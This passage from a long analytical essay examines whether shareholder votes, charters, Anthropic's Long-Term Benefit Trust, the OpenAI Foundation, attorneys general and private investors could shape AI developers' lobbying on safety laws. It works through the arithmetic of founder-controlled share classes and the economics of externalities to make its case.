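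The other 50.1 per cent belongs to a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that this percentage is fixed, so selling more stock does not dilute it. This gives founders stronger control than the usual arrangement, in which they hold shares with ten votes each and lose control gradually as they sell. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their stock and keep a say over the controlling vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent.

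Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic describes their holders as mainly "strategic business partners". Amazon is the largest Class N holder that Zinner lists, and Google has 13.4 per cent of the company. Together the two own 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no general votes. When it listed, Anthropic sold another 313 million Class N shares for about $26 billion to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A and gain a vote, but the new votes come out of the same 49.9 per cent.

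The holder of 14 per cent of Anthropic has no votes, though at an ordinary company campaigners would try to win over a holder of that size first. Suppliers do have some power through their contracts, which set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. Even if one did, a chip supplier would be unlikely to press for laws that might slow chip purchases.

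The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a single Class T share that lets it choose four of the company's seven directors but not vote on a lobbying proposal.

Two clauses could let the public shareholders decide a vote. Under one of them, if no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal that Class A holders backed by 60 to 40 would then pass by the same margin. This can't happen often, because seven founders choosing between yes and no always produce a majority of at least four if all seven vote. For a deadlock on a lobbying proposal, at least one founder would have to abstain, or enough would have to leave to make the number even, and the rest would have to split equally.

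The other clause ends founder control altogether by eliminating the Class F share if the number of founders still at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave for that to happen. Class A holders would then decide general votes, including those on lobbying proposals, and elect three directors. They still wouldn't control the company, because the trust would continue to choose the other four. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over if enough of them leave.

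### SpaceX's stricter terms

SpaceX uses the more familiar design, with two classes of shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. The preliminary version, filed in May, left Musk's percentage of the vote blank until the size and price of the offering were known, but said he would be able to control any matter that needed shareholder approval.

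Ten-vote shares make it easy to control a company with a minority of its shares. If one person owns all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one, that person has 10b votes for every 1 − b held by the others, where b is the Class B fraction of all shares. The Class B owner has a majority when 10b exceeds 1 − b, which happens when b is more than one eleventh. Someone with a little over 9 per cent of the shares can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined.

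Musk also controls his board more completely than Anthropic's founders control theirs, since they elect only three of seven directors. SpaceX's Class B holders elect a majority of its board by themselves, so Musk chooses that majority as long as he has most of the Class B votes. He also chooses the remaining directors while he has most of the combined vote. If he sold enough stock to lose his majority of the combined vote, he could still choose most of the board. Nasdaq classes both SpaceX and Anthropic as "controlled companies", a status that exempts a company from some of the exchange's governance rules. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use the exemptions.

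A SpaceX shareholder who can't win a vote will also find it hard to sue. SpaceX is a Texas corporation. According to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, it sends shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a trial. It also forbids class actions, in which many investors sue together and share the cost. These restrictions matter more now that a shareholder has to bring a legal case when a company leaves out their proposal. If SpaceX's terms cover such cases, a small investor would have to bring one alone, over a holding that might be worth a few thousand dollars.

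The terms may not survive. Lawyers told Law360 that somebody would certainly challenge them in court. They also thought the plan might backfire, because investors who can't sue as a group can file an impractical number of separate arbitration claims. That would be a nuisance to SpaceX, and possibly expensive, but investors would need an organised campaign and a legal claim, which dislike of the company's lobbying does not give them.

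### What a vote can show

It takes very little mathematics to see what founder control does to a shareholder proposal. Suppose the controlling holder has a fraction v of the votes and casts all of them against. Everyone else has 1 − v. Call outside support s, meaning the share of those other votes that favours the proposal. The company will then record support of

(1 − v) × s

and the proposal passes only if this is more than one half, which means that

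s > 0.5 / (1 − v).

With no controlling holder, the proposal needs just over half of the votes. If a founder holds 20 per cent of the votes and opposes it, it needs more than 62.5 per cent of the rest. If the opposing holder has 50.1 per cent, the figure for Anthropic's Class F share, it needs more than 100.2 per cent of the rest, so it would fail with 49.9 per cent of the total even if every outside shareholder voted in favour.

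In 2020, 53.5 per cent of votes supported a proposal on Chevron's climate lobbying. The last column below shows what the result would have been with the same level of outside support if Chevron had had a controlling holder who opposed the proposal.

| Controller's share of votes | Outside support needed to pass | Chevron's 53.5% would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 50% | 53.5% |
| 20% | More than 62.5% | 42.8% |
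| 40% | More than 83.3% | 32.1% |
| 50.1% (Anthropic's Class F share) | Impossible | 26.7% |
| 60% (roughly Meta) | Impossible | 21.4% |

The Meta figure comes from Webull, which puts Zuckerberg's share of the vote at about 60 per cent. The Anthropic figure, 26.7 per cent, happens to equal the average support for climate lobbying proposals in early 2024. A climate lobbying proposal that won over most outside investors could therefore get the same overall share of the vote as a run of rather disappointing ones, depending only on who else had votes.

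Outside support equals the published result divided by 1 − v. At Meta this means multiplying by two and a half, so a proposal that records 20 per cent had the support of half the outside votes. The same adjustment applies to the result of As You Sow's 2026 proposal on Meta's electricity use, and to any future proposal on the company's lobbying.

Some common yardsticks for shareholder support stop working unless insiders' votes are excluded. Lindsey Stewart of Morningstar treats support above 30 per cent as a strong prompt for management to act. To record that much, a proposal needs 60 per cent of outside votes at Anthropic and 75 per cent at Meta. The federal rule on proposals creates a worse problem while it remains in force. It lets a company refuse to print a proposal if shareholders have already voted on the subject three times in five years and the latest attempt won less than 25 per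 cent. At Anthropic, a proposal backed by exactly half of the outside vote would record 24.95 per cent, so after a third such vote the company could refuse to print it again.

Adjusting for turnout raises the estimate of outside support, because controlling holders vote all their shares and outsiders don't. If only 80 per cent of the outside votes at Meta are cast, they make up about 35 per cent of all votes cast, not 40, so a proposal with a recorded 20 per cent support won 57.5 per cent of the outside votes cast.

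Anthropic's founders also own ordinary Class A shares, about 240 million each by Lichtenberg's account. Scripps News (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it listed, which at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares. At least a third of those are non-voting Class N, so the founders' personal holdings are about 14 per cent of Class A, or slightly more. Together with their Class F votes, this gives the founders around 57 per cent of the general vote. A result like Chevron's would then appear as 23 per cent. The founders' share of the vote will fall towards 50.1 per cent if they give away the stock they have pledged.

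### Whether a losing vote still matters

Defenders of shareholder proposals, such as Kelly Poole of As You Sow, respond that most proposals fail anyway, and that management still learns from them that investors are unhappy.

A vote can carry information without passing. But the 53.5 per cent vote at Chevron also put pressure on directors, because an angry majority could in principle go on to vote against them. It didn't, but the directors had to consider the possibility. Zuckerberg, Musk and Anthropic's founders do not face that threat. At SpaceX, every director owes their seat to Musk. At Anthropic, the founders decide three seats and the trust decides four, so public shareholders could not punish any director.

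Shareholders' other threat is to sell, but an index fund can't make that threat because it has to hold whatever is in its index. A company of Anthropic's size will make up a noticeable part of any broad index that includes it. Yet index funds have the strongest reason to object if one company's lobbying puts costs on the rest of the economy, because they are the most diversified owners.

Other investors can sell, and a lower share price would hurt both the founders and the company. At the offer price, each Anthropic founder's stock was worth about $20 billion, or about $4 billion after the pledged gifts. The company also needs money. Zinner estimates that it has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Unless its earnings grow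 enormously, it will have to raise more from investors or lenders, so it needs them to think well of it.

Outside investors have some influence over Anthropic, but it comes more from money than from votes, and there is no sign yet that they would use it on lobbying. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders' votes would generally not change any result. The shares still opened 34 per cent above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although most of that gain had gone by the end of the next day. Buyers who cared a great deal about having a vote would presumably have paid less.

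Outside votes may also be an unreliable measure of what investors want. A fund manager who knows a proposal can't pass can support it at no risk, to please clients who care about AI safety, and might vote differently if the result were in doubt. Another might not bother to read it. It is hard to know which is more common, so 53 per cent of outside votes at Anthropic would be weaker evidence of investors' views than 53 per cent at Chevron was.

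A losing vote may have more effect outside the company than inside it. A legislator could ask Anthropic's lobbyist why the founders refused a report that most of the company's independent shareholders wanted, and journalists and employees could ask the same question. Someone would first have to calculate and publish the level of support among independent shareholders, because the company's own announcement will show only that the proposal lost by about three to one.

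### The case for founder control

Founder control might still be good for safety. Testing a model for longer, or declining to release it, costs money and lets competitors get ahead. In a company with dispersed owners, investors who wanted faster growth could run their own candidates for the board and replace the people who made that decision, but founders with a majority can ignore such investors. Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026).

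The argument applies to lobbying too. Climate investors assumed that shareholders, or at least enough of them, wanted stricter laws than management did. In AI, shareholders could easily want weaker laws than management does. A strict safety law might reduce a developer's profits for years, and an investor who paid $111 a share on the first morning would have good reason to want the company to lobby against it. Giving such investors more votes would make Anthropic's lobbying worse from the point of view of anyone worried about AI risk.

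This argument is serious, and it is stronger for AI than for oil, because no major oil company had founders who claimed to put safety first. Its strength depends on whether the people in control use their freedom to put safety first. Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, thinks the company plays down in it both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. A prospectus is meant to reassure investors, so it may understate what the founders would do. But if they meant what they told investors, there is less safety spending for founder control to protect.

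Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, is more pessimistic. She compares Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both adopted structures meant to protect a public mission. She concludes that all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, because AI costs so much that they have to keep raising money. This is too sweeping, since Anthropic supported SB 53, but she is right that the need for money puts pressure on these companies. Investors can't dismiss a founder who holds 50.1 per cent of the votes, but the company can run out of money if they stop investing.

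Anthropic's own history also complicates the argument for founder control. The company backed SB 53 in 2025, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that its leaders had never had extra votes before this listing. Its strongest record on regulation therefore comes from a period when outside investors had their own director and the founders had no guaranteed majority. Public investors may be less patient than the private ones who chose an unusual company, so founder control may still be necessary, but nobody has yet seen it protect anything at Anthropic.

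Ownership also doesn't seem to explain how the other developers lobby. According to the company-by-company record on LessWrong, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all worked against part of the EU's AI Act. Google and Meta have controlling founders, OpenAI answers to a foundation, and Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. If dispersed ownership produced better lobbying, Microsoft ought to have lobbied better than the other three.

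Ritter compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. Three years after listing, companies with several share classes were about 19 percentage points ahead of those stocks, and companies with a single class were 2.4 points behind. The difference probably reflects which founders can demand control more than the effect of the share structure. Investors accept weak rights in companies they are desperate to own, and those tend to be the promising ones. The comparison is therefore weak support for the argument that dual-class shares don't hurt investors, and it doesn't measure harm to people who own no shares.

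Founder control, whatever its merits, is a poor reason for refusing to report on lobbying. A lobbying proposal is advisory, so it can't cut a safety budget, replace a director or force a release. Founders who want protection from impatient investors can keep their majority and still publish what they lobby for. If Anthropic's founders decide to do this, four of the seven could pass the proposal even if every outside shareholder opposed it.

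## Charters, trusts and other checks beyond the shareholder vote

Chevron's directors answered only to its shareholders, so anyone who wanted to change the company's lobbying had to persuade shareholders. At Anthropic and OpenAI, others also have power over the board. Both companies' charters include a public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the company's directors, and a non-profit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. OpenAI has also made promises about its governance to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Chevron had no comparable checks, and neither do Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or SpaceX.

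A board can change its company's lobbying at any time. Anyone who can appoint, remove or sue directors might therefore be able to change it without winning a shareholder vote. But the people who designed these arrangements were mostly worried about the release of dangerous models, and the arrangements cover lobbying only if they are read broadly.

### The duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* applies the balancing duty to how the board manages the company's "business and affairs", which would include its lobbying. A board that fought a sound safety law only to protect revenue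 would arguably breach that duty.

In 2023, Anthropic explained why it wanted more than public benefit corporation status. It expected AI to create very large externalities, which are costs to outsiders that an activity's price does not reflect. Those outsiders have no say in an ordinary company, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but Anthropic conceded that they still don't answer to the public.

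If a shareholder complained that Anthropic had backed SB 53 at the expense of profit, its directors could point to the charter, which lets them weigh public benefit against profit. But directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, and Microsoft's could defend support for a costly law as good for the company in the long run. The public benefit form therefore does more to protect a board that wants strict rules than to restrain one that doesn't.

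The duty is a weak restraint because it is easy to meet. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, free of personal conflict, and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Anthropic opposed a strict bill after its directors had read a briefing on it, a shareholder would have to show that no sensible person could oppose that bill. This would be difficult because most bills have some sensible opponents. California's governor, for example, vetoed SB 1047.

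Arguing that the directors had a conflict of interest would also be hard. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict over how to strike the balance, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. A founder with about $20 billion in Anthropic shares could sit on the board, vote to oppose a law that would reduce the shares' value, and probably still count as disinterested.

A reporting rule may be more useful to campaigners. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its public benefit objectives, its progress toward them, and the standards it uses to measure that progress. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so it can leave lobbying out. If it included lobbying, shareholders would get roughly the report that Chevron's shareholders had to campaign for, though the company would still be assessing itself. The charter or bylaws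 can require an outside standard or certification, but adding that requirement would take the board's agreement or the founders' votes.

### Who can sue

People harmed by AI cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty, because directors do not owe it to them. Shareholders can sue if they own enough shares. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares at an unlisted company. At a listed one, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Delaware sets no minimum holding for an ordinary derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook.

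For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, the thresholds are:

- unlisted: 0.02 × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion
- listed: the lesser of $30 billion and $2 million = $2 million

Anthropic's listing left its outside investors without control, but it also made the holding they need to sue 15,000 times smaller. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, according to Zinner, so the required $2 million would buy about 22,500 of the company's roughly 18 billion shares. Eighty investors with $25,000 each could sue together, and a pension fund could easily sue alone. OpenAI is unlisted, so only a few very large holders could meet its threshold.

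They would still have to follow the other rules for derivative suits. Under section 327, the plaintiff must have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November could not bring such a suit over the draft bill the company circulated in October.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and there is no well-known case of a shareholder winning a suit to enforce directors' duty to balance profit with other interests. That may partly reflect how few people could sue. Most public benefit corporations have been unlisted, where a suit requires 2 per cent of the shares, and hardly anyone but insiders and major backers owns that much. But the standard for directors is so low that making it easier to sue may only lead to more defeats. Even a successful suit might not result in damages, because Delaware lets companies exempt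 directors from damages for careless decisions, and a failure to balance is normally treated as no worse than carelessness unless the director had a conflict of interest.

The threat of a suit could be more useful. Directors have to show that their decision was informed, so a careful board would put lobbying on its agenda and keep a record of what it considered.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

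Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors someone to answer to besides investors. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. That aim is the same as the company's. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when the company listed. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board.

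Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four directors through its Class T share. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors it could elect was to increase gradually.

Very few people would have to agree for the trust to change Anthropic's lobbying, whereas campaigners at Chevron won 618 million votes and got only a report. If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they choose new trustees, three of them could install four directors who wanted a different policy on AI law. Those four could outvote the other three directors and instruct the chief executive to adopt it.

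Anthropic's trustees have no electorate, so outside campaigners can only try to persuade them to act on lobbying. The trustees may also consider lobbying outside their remit. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected the trust to focus on long-range issues, such as whether the company evaluates future models for catastrophic risk, and to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. Popular AI reports that, according to the 2026 prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or setting strategy. Lobbying against a law on catastrophic risk could reasonably count as either a long-range issue or strategy, and the founders and trustees might disagree about which.

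Anthropic must also warn the trust before taking certain actions. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares, neither of which concerns lobbying. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. On loops' reading of the charter, the trust could do so only through the directors it appoints.

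The trust has no public record of acting on Anthropic's lobbying. It could have given advice in private, since it doesn't have to publish its work. Outsiders couldn't read the agreement that governs the trust until Anthropic filed it with the prospectus in late October 2026.

The trust lacked its board majority for part of 2026. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes. Jay Kreps, a trust appointee, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it went without one for more than four months just before Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked.

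### Who the trustees are and who can overrule them

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, founded an AI alignment research group, but he has left and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The change in membership may not matter much for lobbying, because a former central banker probably knows more than most AI researchers about what lobbyists can do to a bill.

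The trustees' independence is a bigger worry. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust, its chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs in a statement that Anthropic published. He was perhaps the trustee best qualified to question the company's policy work. In August 2026 he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Chris Lehane, who holds the same title at OpenAI, speaks for that company on AI law. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper, but trustees who might want such a job have a reason to avoid quarrels with management.

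The founders may also be able to get around the trustees. Under the 2023 design, most changes to the trust needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without them. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried calls this a kill switch and approves of it. He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that trustees who can lose their power will back off before they go too far. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor. If the trustees and founders disagreed over lobbying, the employees could decide the outcome.

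Fried's main reservation is that the trust is untested, and he would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years before anyone copied it. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Both are right, and the lack of information makes the problem worse, because outsiders could not tell a trust that persuaded management in private from one that never tried.

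### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust because it controls every seat on the company's board. It kept this power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

OpenAI's memorandum with California also let a safety committee inside the Foundation require changes to safety procedures. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, and that it would tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

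The mission-only rule is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. If it covered lobbying, OpenAI's directors could not oppose a safety law on the grounds that it would cost the company money. The more natural reading is that the undertakings cover what OpenAI builds and not what it asks legislators for, since the safety committee's powers concern models and procedures. Arguably, though, the rule does cover lobbying on a safety testing law, because such a law is obviously a safety issue.

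OpenAI's conduct fits the narrower reading. Six months after it made these promises, it backed the state bill to limit developers' liability. Its directors may have thought the bill served the mission. If not, either the promises don't cover lobbying or nobody able to enforce them chose to try. The Foundation has no public record of changing the company's position on a bill. It also doesn't control Greg Brockman's personal donations, such as the one to Leading the Future.

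Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends company board meetings as a non-voting observer. Fried told Gioino that Sam Altman had selected the company's board himself. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors who serve on both boards will be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

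The attorneys general are the more promising part of the arrangement. They have a continuing role in OpenAI's governance and don't need to own shares. Oil campaigners had no equivalent, although attorneys general did sue oil companies for deception. The leverage that attorneys general have over OpenAI may grow when it tries to go public. Fried would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the 2025 agreement to get a better valuation. They could then ask for a public account of OpenAI's lobbying in return, which would be a small concession for the company.

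### When guardians use their power

Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, count only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Fried concludes that the directors set back the cause they were trying to protect, though an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns.

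The Ben & Jerry's case is closer to lobbying because the dispute was political. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it on the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement. Several US states sold Unilever holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, although it had other troubles at the time. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

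These precedents are discouraging for a mission body that wants to use its power, but changing a company's lobbying should be easier than removing a chief executive or withdrawing a product. The decision can be private, customers lose nothing, and only the policy staff have to carry it out. It becomes harder if managers think the law in question threatens the business, because the mission body would then need them to cooperate on something they care about a great deal.

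### Asking to see the records

Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records under section 220 of the state's corporation law, even if the company is not listed. They need a proper purpose, meaning one connected with their interests as shareholders, but they do not need a minimum stake.

In January 2013 the New York State Common Retirement Fund, a pension fund, relied on this right when it sued the chipmaker Qualcomm for records of its political spending. Within two months, Qualcomm agreed to publish what it spent, including payments to trade associations, and the fund dropped the suit. Qualcomm responded faster than Chevron did after a majority vote, and gave investors more useful information. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the fund was entitled to the records.

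Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders now have to describe their purpose and the records they want in some detail, and they can normally get only formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, not emails. This seriously limits what they can learn about lobbying, since policy staff can decide to oppose a bill and brief the lobbyists without involving the board.

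Public benefit corporations may be a partial exception. If their directors review lobbying to show that they made an informed decision, they will create the minutes and briefing papers that shareholders can still request under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. But companies usually ask shareholders to keep these records confidential, so an investor might learn what Anthropic had lobbied for and be unable to tell anyone. SpaceX's shareholders can't use section 220 because the company is incorporated in Texas.

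### Private investors and the pension funds behind them

Investors in an unlisted company can negotiate rights before they invest, which people who buy oil shares on the stock market cannot do. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61 per cent of the directors or the one director whom the preferred shareholders elected, according to loops. An unpublished agreement listed those decisions, and investors could in principle have asked for the list to include lobbying.

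The contracts Anthropic has published cover other matters. Rijo describes financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google that tie money to chip deliveries and revenue. Google could tie up to $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. Google has since paid about $10 billion of its promised financing early by buying shares at the listing, and Zinner puts the remainder at another $10 billion, subject to conditions. A safety law that delayed a model could delay revenue and therefore some of that money. This gives Anthropic an extra reason to oppose such a law, though a small one for a company that had just raised $117 billion.

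These investors also have an interest in weak regulation. Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic, has committed up to $42 billion in loans to cover the rent, at 9 per cent interest in normal conditions, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. It could lose money as a lessor, lender and shareholder if strict rules slowed Anthropic down. Google sells Anthropic computing power, competes with it, and opposed SB 1047. Some venture capital firms that back AI developers also donate to Leading the Future. Campaigners who asked investors like these to restrain a developer's lobbying would be asking them to argue against their own lobbying.

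Charities that own Anthropic shares might have been more sympathetic. But Rijo found that two of them had given Amodei irrevocable proxies, so he casts their votes.

Pension funds have better reasons to object, because they are diversified owners and their members would suffer from an AI disaster whichever company caused it. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) similarly argues that the risks of an AI downturn would fall partly on people who own no AI stocks.

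Many pension funds invest in private technology companies through venture capital. A pension fund typically commits money for about ten years, and the venture firm decides what to buy and how to vote. The pension fund can't easily withdraw, and if it tries to manage the investments itself, it may lose its legal protection from the venture fund's debts. It has the most influence just before it commits to the firm's next fund, when it can ask about lobbying and political donations and make its investment conditional on the answers. But the most successful firms, which are often the ones with stakes in frontier developers, can turn investors away. Asking about the venture firm's own donations would probably achieve more than asking about the lobbying of a developer in which the firm holds a few per cent.

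Some pension funds have invested directly, as the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan did in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Others may receive Anthropic shares after the listing, when venture firms pass them on to their investors. Any fund with at least $2 million of these shares could ask for board papers on lobbying. It could also sue without the founders' permission if it thought the directors had ignored the company's public purpose.

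## Risk from the core product

Even a pension fund that could force and win a vote at Anthropic might not want what campaigners want, because a strict safety law could reduce the value of its shares. People who doubt that climate remedies will transfer sometimes draw a false contrast between oil companies, which they say cause an externality, and AI developers, which they say sell a dangerous core product. The two industries do differ in a related way.

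### Who pays for the harm

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described externalities, the costs an activity imposes on outsiders that its price does not reflect, and proposed a tax to correct them (Condon, *Is Climate Change an Externality?*). In one of his examples, retold in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023), factory owners could have made their chimneys practically smokeless but had little reason to, because their neighbours paid for the extra laundry, artificial light and damaged buildings.

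Suppose a product costs a company c to make and does d of harm to outsiders. The company will make it whenever the price is above c, but it is worth making only if the buyer values it at more than c + d. A tax of d would raise the company's cost to c + d, so it would make the product only when the price is above that.

A harm can come from a company's core product and also be an externality, meaning that people outside the transaction bear it. Oil's effect on the climate is one example. Most of the emissions from a barrel of oil are released when a customer burns it, which is why Chevron said that targets for its customers' emissions would conflict with its plan to produce more oil and gas.

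An AI catastrophe would also be both. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, nearly all the victims would be people who had never bought anything from the developer. Its founders and staff might die too, but a harm can be an externality even if the producer suffers a little of it. Anthropic's seven founders would collect a large part of the profit from a reckless release and suffer a tiny part of the harm.

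The price of an AI subscription also would not reflect the danger unless the developer expected to pay for the damage. A company worth $1.5 trillion cannot pay for more than $1.5 trillion in damage, and the liability bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would have limited what developers owed.

### How much profit the company would have to give up

The real difference, if there is one, is whether the harm is separable, meaning that a company could reduce it while keeping most of its profitable business. An oil company can stop burning unwanted gas at its wells, known as flaring, and go on selling oil, but it can't eliminate its customers' emissions without selling less oil. The restated claim is that the main risk from AI, like those customers' emissions, is not separable.

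Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, provide a way to measure this. They were answering the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that companies should make money and leave ethics to individuals and governments. They imagine a company choosing between a dirty technology, which does damage d, and a clean one, which does none but earns less. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ between 0 (indifference) and 1 (caring as much about other people's losses as about the company's profit). A shareholder votes for the clean technology if

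λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d

The right-hand side is the profit given up per dollar of damage avoided. In their example, the dirty technology earns $150 and does $60 of damage, and the clean one earns $100. The ratio is 50/60, so only shareholders with a λ above five sixths would vote for the clean one.

Hart and Zingales use "separable" in another sense, calling a harm separable if individuals could undo it as efficiently as the company could avoid it. In the usual example, corporate charity, shareholders can donate the money themselves, so the company may as well maximise profit. But when Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings, shareholders who spend their dividends on gun control may achieve less than the company would by not selling the magazines. Hart and Zingales conclude that shareholders should vote on such policies. By their reasoning, the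 tie between an AI developer's product and its danger is a reason for a vote, because nobody can use dividends to undo a catastrophe.

The size of the damage matters as much as the lost profit. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost a developer's shareholders $200 billion and make a $100 trillion catastrophe one percentage point less likely. The law would avoid $1 trillion of expected damage, so the ratio of cost to avoided damage is 0.2, and a shareholder who cared even moderately about other people would vote for it. If the law reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point, the ratio would be 2, and even a shareholder who valued other people's losses as much as their own would vote against it. Shareholders who agree about a law's cost can therefore disagree about whether to support it because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

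The same test works for lobbying. Zingales (2019), in slides that share the paper's title, asks whether the investor Carl Icahn should abstain from lobbying even if that reduces value. Let q be the amount by which a company's lobbying reduces a law's chance of passing. If the company stops, it gives up q times the profit that the law would cost it, and avoids q times the damage that the law would prevent. The q cancels:

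(q × profit lost) / (q × damage avoided) = profit lost / damage avoided

How easily a developer can separate its lobbying from its core product therefore depends on the law in question. It would lose a great deal if it didn't fight a ban on larger models, but little if the law required only inexpensive tests.

Hart and Zingales also point out that a company that gives up a dirty technology may lose its customers to a competitor that does even more damage. AI developers make this argument when people ask them to slow down. It is a fair argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one for opposing a law, because a law binds domestic competitors too. Anthropic has said it won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does, and legislation is the obvious way to make that happen, though foreign developers would remain a problem.

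### What the climate record shows

If lobbying remedies fail when harm is inseparable from a company's core product, they should have changed lobbying by oil companies less than lobbying by technology, consumer or utility companies. A proper test would compare each sector's lobbying before and after campaigners applied pressure. Leippold and colleagues only identified which companies lobby against climate policy.

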